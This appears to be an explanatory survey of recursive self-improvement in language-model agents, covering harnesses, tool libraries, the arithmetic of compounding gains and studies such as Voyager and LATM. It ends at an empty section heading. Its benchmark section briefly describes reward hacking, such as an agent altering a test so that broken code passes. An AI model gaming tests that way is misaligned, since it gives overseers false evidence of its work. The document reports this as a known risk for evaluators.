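# Recursive self-improvement in LLM agents: how far tool-building can compound and what limits it

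## Agents, tools and the software around a model

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps make itself more capable and then uses the added capability to make the next improvement. In the mid-1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined the extreme case, in which machines design better machines, which then design better ones again. Engineers now routinely build a far more modest version, in which agents that run on large language models write small programs for their own use, keep those that work, and call them in later tasks. These gains may compound, with each one making the next larger or quicker to reach, or they may only add up. Which happens depends on what part of the agent changes and what that change goes on to do.

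### The model and its harness

The Belfer Center's glossary defines a large language model as a deep learning model that learns from large bodies of text to generate and interpret language, typically by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine those predictions. Training sets the weights, a process that Lee Robinson's *Understanding AI* likens to a program loop that runs many times and adjusts them slightly on each pass. The weights normally stay the same after training, and a model whose weights do not change is called fixed, or "frozen" in many papers. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model in an agent as stateless, meaning that information from one call is not available in the next unless other software supplies it again.

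A language model by itself only returns text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that lets it act, see the results and continue. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt with instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. A tool is any program the agent can call through this loop. People usually supply the first tools, but the loop doesn't require tools to be written by a person.

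The prompt grows with every pass, but it has to fit in the model's context window, which Bolin defines as the maximum number of tokens in a single call, input and output together. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one request and use up the whole window. To prevent this, Codex uses compaction. Once the prompt passes a certain length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it, and the agent continues from there.

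The harness, or scaffold, is all the software around the model, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the two words as alternatives, and adds that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair, *A* = (*θ*, *Σ*), where *θ* is the model's weights and *Σ* is the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools, and control logic such as routing and safety constraints. The notation is useful because it separates changes to the weights from changes to the scaffold.

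Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, point out that anyone, including the agent, can inspect and edit a harness from outside. A harness is mostly text files and code, which is what coding agents usually work on.

A skill is a stored procedure, in instructions or code, that an agent can load for later tasks. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes skills as folders of instructions, scripts and other resources that agents find and load as needed. Loading them on demand saves space in the context window. According to Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026), a skill's name and description take about 50 tokens, the full instruction file about 500, and reference files 2,000 or more. At that rate, the names and descriptions of two hundred skills take up about 10,000 tokens before the agent opens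 any of them.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose an agent is working through the bug reports for a large accounting program. The first report is about wrong dates on exported invoices. The agent searches the code for "date", gets hundreds of matches, and opens file after file, ruling out old copies and test files, until it finds the faulty function. The second report is about rounding, and the agent repeats the same kind of search.

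The loop starts with *noticing a need*. The same series of searches appears in the records of both tasks, and the agent (or a separate step that reads the records afterwards) identifies it as work worth automating. Next the agent *writes* a short program that takes the name of a function and returns its definition and every place in the code that uses it, leaving out tests and old copies. Then it *tests* the program, which it can do by running it on a few functions it has already located and checking the output. This shows only that the program works as intended. A more demanding test is whether the agent fixes more bugs with the program than without it, or fixes the same bugs in fewer steps.

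The agent then uses the test results to decide whether to *keep or discard* the program. If it keeps the program, it saves it in its tools folder with a one-line description; otherwise, it deletes it. The last stage is *reuse*. When the third bug report arrives, the harness lists the search program among the available tools, and the agent calls it instead of opening files one at a time.

Real cases are similar, though people often carry out some of the stages. Anthropic staff noticed that Claude, the company's model, kept writing the same script to apply the house style to slides. They asked Claude to save the script as a tool for itself, and it is now stored in a skill folder with a short document on when to use it.

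Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, put the same cycle into symbols. Let *A*ₜ be the whole agent in round *t*, model and harness together. One function, *P*, proposes a changed version. A second, *F*, returns that version with feedback on it, such as test results. A third, *R*, compares the candidate with the current agent and decides what to retain:

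*A*ₜ₊₁ = *R*(*A*ₜ, *F*(*P*(*A*ₜ)))

*P* covers writing, *F* covers testing, *R* covers keeping or discarding, and reuse happens when *A*ₜ₊₁ runs. The formula doesn't guarantee that the next agent is better than the last one. If *F* returns misleading feedback, the loop runs just as smoothly but keeps the wrong things.

### Retrying, improving, and improving at improving

People describe three quite different things as an agent "improving itself", and most of the confusion in the subject comes from running them together.

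An agent can improve its output by retrying. If its first patch fails the tests, it can read the error message and write a second one that passes. This doesn't improve the agent itself, because what it learned was held only in the context window, so the agent starts the next bug report without that knowledge. Chen and colleagues distinguish methods that improve outputs, whose gains are lost when the episode ends, from methods that modify the harness, whose changes accumulate indefinitely.

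The search program is a lasting change, because the agent can use it in every later bug fix. But suppose the agent builds ten such tools, and the tenth takes as long to think of, write and test as the first did, and helps about as much. The agent is then much better at fixing bugs but no better at building tools, so its gains add up without compounding.

For gains to compound, a lasting change has to make the agent better at producing further changes. Suppose the agent writes a program that reads the records of its past tasks and ranks the most frequent operations by the time they take. This program improves the first stage of the loop, so that every later tool meets a more pressing need. A faster and more reliable way of testing new tools would improve the third stage. Only changes of this sort are recursive in the strict sense. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026)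 uses as its criterion whether a retained modification changes how the next improvement comes about. Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction between "object-level" skills, which act on the task, and "meta-level" skills, which act on the agent's own configuration. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a design with this distinction built in. A single editable program contains one agent that does the tasks and another that proposes changes, and the system can rewrite both.

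The line between these kinds of change is harder to draw in practice than the definitions suggest. The search program was meant for accounting code, but the agent's own harness is also code, so a tool that finds functions quickly may well help the agent modify itself. Telling which kind of change a tool represents therefore requires a comparison, because its purpose is not enough to settle the question. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which is about robots, distinguishes whether the system acts better from whether its new procedure teaches better. In one of the controls it describes, the rest of the system improves while the original improver (the part that proposes changes) stays in place. If the resulting agents are as good as those from the updated improver, then updating the improver contributed nothing.

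Some writers require more. Philipp Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, begins with a definition close to the strict one, a persistent change that improves both future performance and the ability to produce later improvements. Schmid adds that the system must also get better at judging, so that later rounds face a harder test that it still cannot cheat, and concludes that no public system does this. Chen and colleagues likewise reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that change the criteria of improvement as well as themselves. Compounding seems to require less than this. An agent could find useful changes faster and faster while the test stayed the same, and its gains would compound until the test had no harder tasks left. A fixed test does limit how long anyone could observe the compounding.

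### Changing the harness and training a new model

Every change so far has left the weights alone. The alternative is to train the existing model further or produce a new one. Ren and colleagues describe training as slower and more expensive, with stable effects across everything the model does. Changes to the harness are faster, more dependent on context and easier to reverse. Undoing the search program, for example, only requires deleting a file. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compares changing the harness to changing a craftsman's workshop while his hands stay the same. Better tools let him do more but don't make his hands more dexterous. The two approaches can also be combined. In SEAL, one of the methods that Zhou and colleagues review, a model generates its own training material, and training on it changes the model's weights.

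"Recursive self-improvement" is used for both routes, but in research on software agents it now commonly refers to improving the harness. *GUARD* (2026) starts from a frozen model inside a harness and defines the aim of recursive self-improvement as turning past experience into persistent edits that improve future runs. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) also records this usage, in which the loop improves something outside the model and the model stays frozen. The *GUARD* definition requires only that future runs go better, so a system can meet it without getting any better at improving itself. A paper with "recursive" in its title may therefore report only a lasting change.

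AI companies generally use "recursive self-improvement" to mean something larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says that the company is not there yet. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and many other AI companies are pursuing recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a note from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two researchers use the phrase for AI that speeds up AI research and development, which they had modelled with seven economists. In this sense, the loop involves a whole company's staff, computing power and training runs, and each full cycle produces a new model, whereas a cycle in the harness sense may only add a file to a folder. Evidence about one loop is therefore of little use in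 judging the other. A coding agent that improves its own search tool has not shown that it could design its successor, and the share of a company's code that AI writes is not a measure of whether an agent's tools compound.

### Benchmarks, held-out tasks and pass@1

An agent or a researcher needs a score to decide whether a change is worth keeping. The score usually comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the results. Two benchmarks recur throughout the research on coding agents.

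- SWE-bench tests whether an agent, given a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, can write a code change that fixes the problem and passes the project's own tests.
- Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can complete whole technical jobs, such as building the Linux kernel from source or training a machine learning model.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of SWE-bench, takes its bug reports from popular Python projects. A solution counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. According to Anthropic, models went from solving a low single-digit percentage of SWE-bench problems to solving nearly all of them in two years, so a better harness can raise the newest models' scores only slightly.

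Most papers report pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves when it gets one attempt at each. If an agent has an even chance on every task, its pass@1 is 50%, but the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. A harness that made three attempts without reporting it, and had a reliable way of picking the right one, would appear far better although no single attempt had improved. For its main results, *GUARD* therefore turns off the machinery that pools and reviews candidate answers and gives the improved agent a single run, the same number as the original. Pass@1 also varies between runs because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so Anthropic advises several trials per task.

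Another problem arises when the same tasks are used both to choose a change and to measure it. Suppose a change makes the agent's search program skip a folder that is irrelevant in all thirty test tasks. The score goes up, but the agent can then miss a bug in that folder when it works on another codebase. Researchers guard against this with held-out tasks, which they use only to check whether a gain is general, never to choose or tune a change. *Better Harness*, a recipe from the software company LangChain for improving a harness automatically, relies on held-out tasks because "agents are famous cheaters", and adds human review as a second check.

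Reward hacking is cheating that raises the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Schmid's example is an agent that alters a test so that broken code passes. Held-out tasks expose changes that help only on tasks the agent has seen. They are less useful against a trick that works on every task, because if the same buggy program grades both sets of tasks, exploiting the bug will raise both scores.

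## The argument that tool-building could compound

I. J. Good made the argument in print at least twice. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" will then follow. His better-known 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

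Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the passage and remarks that many people have questioned it since. For Yudkowsky, the open question is how much further improvement a system gets from using its improvements to improve itself.

Good started from a machine that already outperforms everyone. An agent that writes its own search program is nowhere near that, so the argument for tool-building needs premises of its own:

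1. An agent can build tools that make it better at some kind of work.
2. Building tools is itself work of that kind, so some of the tools make the agent better at building tools.
3. The agent keeps those tools and uses them to build the next ones.
4. Each gain in tool-building ability leads to another that is at least as large in percentage terms.

If all four premises hold, the agent's ability grows by at least a constant percentage each round and never levels off. Agents already build useful tools and keep them, so most of the dispute is about the premise that the gains don't shrink from one round to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the general form of this premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

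### Engelbart's laboratory and Hanson's UberTool

In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed a research programme that relied on tool-builders using their own tools. He wanted to build computer tools for people who work on hard intellectual problems. Building such tools is itself a hard intellectual problem, so the tools should also help their makers. Partly for that reason, Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. A group of four to six people would develop whatever made them better at this development work. If the gains were not obvious after a year or so, they should start measuring more carefully. Later the work would split, with one group making tools for the researchers and another making systems for everybody else.

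*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about such loops in 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist, imagined a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself, uses them to make its own tool developers more productive, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that tools do improve one another in cycles, sometimes fast, but that these cycles usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

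Engelbart's laboratory was the closest real case Hanson knew of. It had a skilled team and the right idea very early. In 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools did not seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much, because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and these insights usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

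Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outpaced the rest of the world, but gave a different reason. The computer helped people record and rearrange their ideas, but those ideas still came from brains that the computer could not improve. Yudkowsky thought the outcome would be different if the tool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the intellectual work. Hanson objected to treating minds as special. People have repeatedly found new things they could deliberately change, each of which made it easier to improve everything else, and Hanson saw no reason to call only changes to mental architecture "recursive".

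One laboratory that lost its funding is weak evidence for either explanation, but the two have different implications for agents. On Yudkowsky's account, an agent is better placed than Engelbart's team because it does the thinking as well as the mechanical work, but if its model is fixed, its tools don't change the model that produces its ideas. On Hanson's account, an agent that builds tools by itself would still miss most of the small discoveries that make tools good.

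In the debate, Yudkowsky describes Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s to improve its own methods of improvement. It used heuristics (rules of thumb for finding promising things to try), some of which proposed new heuristics and could be applied to any heuristic, including themselves. For example, Eurisko began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. It designed fleets for the war game Traveller and became champion without having played a human before. Most of the conceptual effort went into finding a way to write the heuristics so that they could modify one another without usually breaking.

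Even so, Eurisko "ran out of steam", in Yudkowsky's words. Its changes to itself did not lead to enough further changes, even though Lenat helped prune the heuristics. Yudkowsky's explanation is that Eurisko made its changes either blindly or by simple rules, so it searched a huge space of possible changes very slowly. Lenat's own theory, which Hanson found quite plausible, was that Eurisko lacked everyday knowledge, and this led him to move on to Cyc, a project to write down such knowledge for computers. A language model has absorbed a great deal of everyday knowledge and seldom edits code blindly, so an agent need not stall for either reason. But Eurisko shows that a program can stop improving even when it has full access to its own rules for improvement.

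### When the gains run out

Yudkowsky used a compiler to show how a loop can feed back into itself and still stop. A compiler translates a program into code that a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler also makes the program faster. A programmer could run such a compiler on its own source code. The compiler would then work faster but would still make the same improvements, so a second pass would add nothing, unless the compiler normally runs out of time before it has tried every possible improvement. In that case, a faster version gets through more of them. If the first pass made it 20% faster, Yudkowsky reckoned, the second would bring the total to 24% and the third to 24.8%, but the total would never pass 25% because each gain is a fifth of the one before.

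The same arithmetic works for an agent's tools. Suppose round *n* multiplies the agent's ability to improve itself by (1 + *g*ₙ), and each gain is *r* times the last, so that *g*ₙ₊₁ = *r* × *g*ₙ. After *N* rounds the ability stands at

(1 + *g*₁)(1 + *g*₂) … (1 + *g*_N)

times its starting level. If *r* is below 1, the gains shrink fast enough for this product to approach a finite limit, however many rounds follow. With a first gain of 20% and *r* = 0.5, the later gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the ability levels off near 1.46 times the start. If *r* = 1, every round adds 20%, and ten rounds give 6.2 times the start.

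| *r* | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 0.9 | 1.65 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 6.2 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 1.82 | 15.6 | no limit |

Three rounds are not enough to tell *r* = 0.9 from *r* = 1. The totals differ by about 5%, which is well within the noise of a typical benchmark, yet the loop at *r* = 0.9 levels off at 6.7 times its starting ability while the loop at *r* = 1 keeps improving. A ratio below 1 can still allow a large improvement, and at *r* = 0.9 the agent would take a long time to level off. This makes it hard to accept the claim, in a LessWrong summary of Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, that a process able to improve others should either go flat or explode when turned on itself, with almost nothing in between.

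Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor. A chain reaction dies down if each neutron produces, on average, fewer than one new neutron. In the Chicago pile of December 1942, the average was 1.0006, and neutron levels doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The length of each round therefore matters as well as the ratio, but if the ratio is below 1, quicker rounds only bring the agent to its limit sooner.

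Yudkowsky sets out three positions on what the ratio would be for AI. In the "intelligence fizzle", it is below 1 because each further step takes exponentially more work. Work *w* then returns only log(*w*), and reinvesting that return adds next to nothing. With *w* = 1,000, the first return is 6.908 (in natural logarithms), and adding it to the original work raises the return only to 6.915. In the "intelligence combustion", which Yudkowsky attributes roughly to Hanson, the ratio is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy, and AI raises growth gradually because no single system does more than a tiny part of the work. In the "intelligence explosion", the ratio is well above 1 because an AI could improve its own basic algorithms and speed, which people have never been able to do with their brains. All three positions are reasoned guesses about AI in general, not measurements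 of an agent building tools.

A growth equation describes the same feedback over time instead of round by round:

d*S*/d*t* = *kS*ᵖ

Here *S* is the system's ability, *k* sets the initial speed, and *p* measures how strongly ability feeds back into the rate of improvement. Two opposing effects determine *p*. Better tools speed up the search for the next improvement, but the system finds the easiest improvements first, so each later one is harder to find.

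Let *S* start at 1 and grow at first by 0.2 a month. If *p* = 0, there is no feedback and gains don't compound, so the ability rises by 0.2 every month and reaches 3 after ten months. If *p* is between 0 and 1, growth accelerates, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At *p* = 0.5, the first doubling takes 4.1 months and the second 5.9. At *p* = 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes 3.5 months. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At *p* = 2, the first three take 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 months, and the formula gives an infinite ability at month five. A real system would first run short of something the equation leaves out, such as computing power.

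The threshold is 1 in both models, but what happens below it differs. A loop with *r* fixed below 1 approaches a ceiling, while a system with *p* below 1 keeps growing forever, by a smaller percentage each period. Shrinking percentage gains therefore do not establish that an agent has a ceiling.

### The work that tools leave untouched

One reason for gains to shrink applies even if good tools never become harder to find. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If a tool makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

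1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose an agent takes an hour to produce a new tool, spending 30 minutes writing code and 30 minutes testing it. It then builds a code generator that makes the writing ten times faster. Writing now takes 3 minutes, so the next tool takes 33 minutes in total, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Even a generator that wrote code instantly would leave the 30 minutes of testing, so no tool for writing code can yield more than a 2-fold speed-up.

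If the agent makes the writing ten times faster again, the job drops from 33 minutes to 30.3. This second tool yields a gain of 9%, compared with 82% for the first, so *r* is about 0.11. To keep the gains compounding, the agent has to speed up the testing, and then whatever takes longest after that.

Yudkowsky made a similar calculation about Engelbart. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of writing labour spent fighting the typewriter, an expected 20% improvement from easy cutting and pasting would be only 2%. Dependence on outsiders also shrinks the gain. If a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making the group 50% more productive adds just 0.5% to that progress.

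An agent that builds software tools avoids one such dependence, since it does not need a new chip factory for each round. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* looks at AI development as a whole and considers whether software progress alone could sustain an explosion while hardware stays constant. A tool-building agent still has to wait for tests to run and for the model to respond, and a faster search program does not shorten either wait.

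### Proof and measurements from coding agents

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, from September 2026, brings a proof and some data to the question. The proof concerns an agent that revises its work again and again and receives a quality score between 0 and 1. Let *V*₀ be the score at the start, and suppose round *t* raises the expected score by at least *η*ₜ, which is always more than zero. The gains can never add up to more than the room left at the start:

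*η*₁ + *η*₂ + *η*₃ + … ≤ 1 − *V*₀

Gains can continue forever under a fixed ceiling only if they shrink toward zero. If the ceiling is 1, an agent that starts at 0.6 has 0.4 left to gain, and steady gains of 0.05 a round would use that up in eight rounds. The result also holds for any lower fixed ceiling. The researchers checked the algebra in Lean, a system that verifies proofs by computer.

The researchers call their proof elementary and are more interested in what could move the ceiling. At any moment, an agent's model and harness limit the changes it can produce. Trying again searches within that reachable set, but a new tool may enlarge it. In their example, an agent is stuck on a flaky test, one that sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the code. The agent writes a small script that isolates the test, and in later rounds it can check fixes that it couldn't check before, with no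 change to its weights. If rewriting the harness can widen the reachable set in this way, gains need not shrink steadily while the model is fixed, though the researchers assume that the model still sets a final limit. They call the widening a hypothesis and point out that it would not be enough for lasting growth, because each widening could bring less than the one before.

One experiment measured how much a simple coding agent improved over four rounds of trying to fix each of 55 reported bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. The agent used either Claude Sonnet or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, both made by Anthropic. In later rounds, it received either nothing from its previous attempt, its previous patch, or the patch and a list of the tests that still failed. Each combination of bug, model and feedback was run five times, for a total of 1,650 runs. Sonnet's best score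 so far, measured as the share of tests passed, rose by an average of 15.6 percentage points in the second round, 6.8 in the third and 2.9 in the fourth. Haiku's rose by 9.7, 3.6 and 3.3.

The pattern fits the proof, but the design of the experiment could have produced at least part of it. The agent stopped working on a task once it passed, so solved tasks added zeros to the average, and the remaining tasks were harder. The type of feedback made no detectable difference, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. More important for tool-building, these runs measured repeated attempts at the same bug. They did not test whether tools kept from one task improved the agent's work on the next, let alone helped it build better tools.

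The researchers also looked at 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company, where a session was a run of commits (saved sets of code changes) less than four hours apart. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the amount of changed code fell from commit to commit. On average, each commit was about 77% as large as the one before. This decline is weak evidence that the process was converging, because human programmers' commits shrink too. In 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools, each commit was about 86% as large as the previous one. Programmers tend to make the big changes first and then tidy up, which doesn't show that they have reached the limit of their ability. The amount of code changed is also a poor measure of ability, since sessions with a stronger Claude model kept the same share of the code they wrote as sessions with a weaker one.

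The researchers describe an experiment that could separate these explanations, but they did not run it. It would keep the model fixed and compare four harnesses: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one in which the agent can write tools and keep them for later rounds. Every agent would work through every round on the same tasks, even after passing. The results would support the hypothesis if only the agent with the last harness went on to solve further kinds of task during a run. They would count against the hypothesis if all four agents solved the same tasks, or if their gains all faded like those of human programmers.

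### Why a capped score cannot settle the question

The proof applies only when scores have a maximum, as the researchers acknowledge, and then it applies to any agent. Even an agent whose ability doubled every week would gain less and less on a test that stops at 100%.

Suppose an agent solves 50% of a benchmark, then 90%, 98% and 99.6% in successive rounds. Its gains are 40 points, 8 and 1.6, which looks like a loop with *r* = 0.2 that has almost stopped. But its failure rate falls fivefold each round, from 50% to 10%, 2% and 0.4%. Both descriptions fit the data, and we can't infer from either how the agent would do on harder tasks.

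Some other measures have no such cap. One is the cost of reaching a set score. If an agent needs $10 of computing to fix a typical bug at 80% reliability, and later $5 and then $2.50, this measure shows improvement even after the agent's score has stopped rising. Counting tokens instead of dollars avoids mistaking a price cut for progress. Another measure is the length of the tasks an agent completes at a set reliability, defined as the time a skilled person would need to do them. Task length can grow from an hour to a day to a month, provided somebody writes tasks that long. The researchers warn that an agent can still overfit these measures or exploit flaws in them, so held-out tasks are as necessary here as for any benchmark.

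Both measures can also apply to the agent's work on itself. If its tenth tool takes half as many tokens to build as its first and helps just as much, the agent has become better at building tools, even if its SWE-bench score has not changed.

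## Building tools, storing them and using them again

An agent can build its tenth tool with less work than its first if it can assemble the tenth from tools it already has. To do that, it has to store its tools, find the right one many tasks later, and call it while writing something new. Researchers have built such systems since 2023, often with better scores. Fewer have checked what share of the stored tools the agents reused, and their results range from almost none to all.

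### From a repeated need to a tool that calls other tools

An agent's own records show where a new tool would help. *AgentSM* (2026) describes an agent that turns questions into database queries and usually makes one tool call per step, even when the same calls always follow one another. The system merges such sequences into a composite tool. It merges only tools used in the same phase of the work, such as exploring the data, and leaves out those needed in several phases. It also caps the size of a composite, because otherwise all the tools could end up merged into one.

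Writing and testing tools are easiest when the agent has examples with known answers. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes LATM, a method in which a model is given three solved examples of a task and writes a Python function that solves them. If the function crashes, the model reads the error and tries again. It then turns three more examples into calls to the function and checks the answers. These worked calls are included in the finished tool to show another model how to turn a written question into a function call. In practice, the test stage was useful mainly for producing these calls, as error messages helped the model correct a mistake only twice in 60 trials.

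Next, the agent has to find the tool. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stores each program under the embedding of a short description. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each new task, the system computes an embedding of a rough plan and the current situation, then retrieves the five programs whose descriptions match it most closely. It may therefore never retrieve a good program if the description is vague.

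The last step is to call stored tools from newer ones. The search program in the accounting example finds a function and every place that uses it. The agent could write a second tool that calls the search program and runs the tests for each of those places. A third tool could call the second after every edit and undo the edit if any test fails. Neither new tool needs its own search code, and if the agent makes the search program faster, all three speed up.

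Tools that call earlier tools are the most direct form of compounding, because an earlier gain makes the next one larger. Suppose the first tool runs three basic commands, and each later tool calls the one before it three times. The second tool then runs 9 commands, the third 27 and the fourth 81, although each is only three lines long. Four separate tools of three commands each would run 12 in total. The agent benefits only if its tasks need those 81 commands in that order.

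### The first libraries

Voyager plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and progress from wooden tools through stone and iron to diamond. GPT-4, with its weights fixed, proposes a task that suits what the agent already has, writes a program to carry it out, and revises the program using errors and messages from the game. Another instance of GPT-4 checks whether the task succeeded. If it did, Voyager adds the program to its library as a skill. After four failed rounds, it moves on to another task. GPT-4 is prompted to write generic functions that can be used in more complex ones, and the prompt includes skills retrieved from the library, so the library directly helps GPT-4 write new skills.

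Wang and colleagues found that Voyager obtained 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents they compared it with. Without its skill library, Voyager's progress flattened in the later stages. The library made little difference to the early tools. Wooden tools took an average of 6 rounds with the library and 7 without it, and stone tools took 11 with it and 9 without. Iron tools took 21 rounds with it and 29 without, and only the version with the library made a diamond tool, in one of three runs. We would expect a late advantage like this if skills build on one another, but three runs per version are too few to be sure.

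The researchers also tested the library on four tasks the agent had not seen. They put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it three attempts at each task. The table gives the average number of rounds that successful attempts took.

| New task | With the library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

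Voyager's skill library cut the number of rounds by between a fifth and a half. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, failed every attempt by itself but succeeded in 4 of 12 with the library. Voyager still succeeded in 11 of 12 without it, so the stored skills mostly saved time. None of these figures measures how often one skill called another. Minecraft also suits this approach unusually well because later skills build on earlier ones. For example, a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds.

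LATM used its tools to save money. Cai and colleagues had GPT-4 write one tool for each of six types of problem, such as sorting words or finding a time when everyone can meet. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much cheaper model, then used the tools on 240 test questions of each type. Its accuracy on scheduling rose from 18.9% to 100%, well above GPT-4's 55.6% without a tool. The smallest gain was on logical deduction, where its accuracy rose from 66.4% to 79.7%, still below GPT-4's 88.8% without a tool.

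If a GPT-4 call costs *C* and a GPT-3.5 call costs *c*, answering *n* questions with GPT-4 alone costs *nC*. If GPT-4 makes a tool and GPT-3.5 uses it to answer the questions, the total is about *C* + *nc*, counting the making of the tool as one call. At the time, *C* was more than 15 times *c*. At exactly 15 times, 240 questions would cost 3,600*c* without the tool and 255*c* with it.

LATM used a stored tool for every test question, but the experiment guaranteed this reuse by supplying hundreds of questions of the same type. When the researchers mixed the types, a third model chose the right tool 95% of the time, with only six to choose from. LATM's gains added up but did not compound, because the tools did not call one another and having six would not have made a seventh easier to write.

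GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper model, could use the tools but often couldn't make them. On three of the six task types, it failed to produce a valid tool in any of five trials, while GPT-4 succeeded in three or four. The functions GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote tended to work only on the examples it had seen.

### Checking whether a system reuses its library

A rising score does not show that the library caused the rise. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) checked whether two systems for mathematics that had reported better accuracy reused what they stored. LEGO-Prover writes computer-checkable proofs and stores lemmas, which are small proven results that can be used in larger proofs. TroVE answers questions by writing Python programs and stores helper functions.

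LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas but rarely reused them. Only 1,233, about 6%, appeared in the prompts for the final, successful proofs. One lemma appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in three. A looser search for lemma names alone found six that appeared in two proofs. TroVE finished with 15 functions, and across 3,201 test questions its correct answers reused a stored function only three times. The functions it reused check whether a number is a perfect square or a prime, and any competent model can write them from scratch.

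Berlot-Attwell and colleagues disabled reuse to find out where the gains came from. They gave LEGO-Prover a separate library for each problem, so nothing could carry over between problems, and it solved only one problem fewer out of 12. TroVE normally writes 15 programs per question, five of which draw on the library, and takes the majority answer. A version that wrote all 15 without the library did better on three of four topics, significantly so on two. The researchers concluded that TroVE's gains came mainly from voting and LEGO-Prover's from repeated correction of failed steps.

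Twelve problems is a small sample, and the result may depend as much on the questions as on the systems. The researchers suspected that TroVE's questions were too varied to share much that Python's standard libraries don't already provide. An agent that fixes hundreds of bugs in one codebase has far more reason to keep its tools.

LEGO-Prover gave similar results with stronger models. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) ran it with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, and this time found no lemma that appeared word for word in two solutions. They also looked for lemmas reused with edits. Retrieved lemmas did leave traces in individual proofs, but they were no more likely than other stored lemmas to leave traces in two proofs.

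The follow-up also found that each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computing as an attempt by a simpler system with no library, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. Given 50 attempts each on a fifth of the test set, LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o solved 29.3% of problems and the simpler system 23.1%. With equal computing, the figures were 23.8% and 23.1%, a difference well within the noise. With GPT-4o mini on the full test set, the simpler system solved 35.9% and LEGO-Prover 17.5%. Building a library takes computing power that the agent could put into more attempts, and here the extra attempts were at least as good a use of it.

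### Tools for one task only

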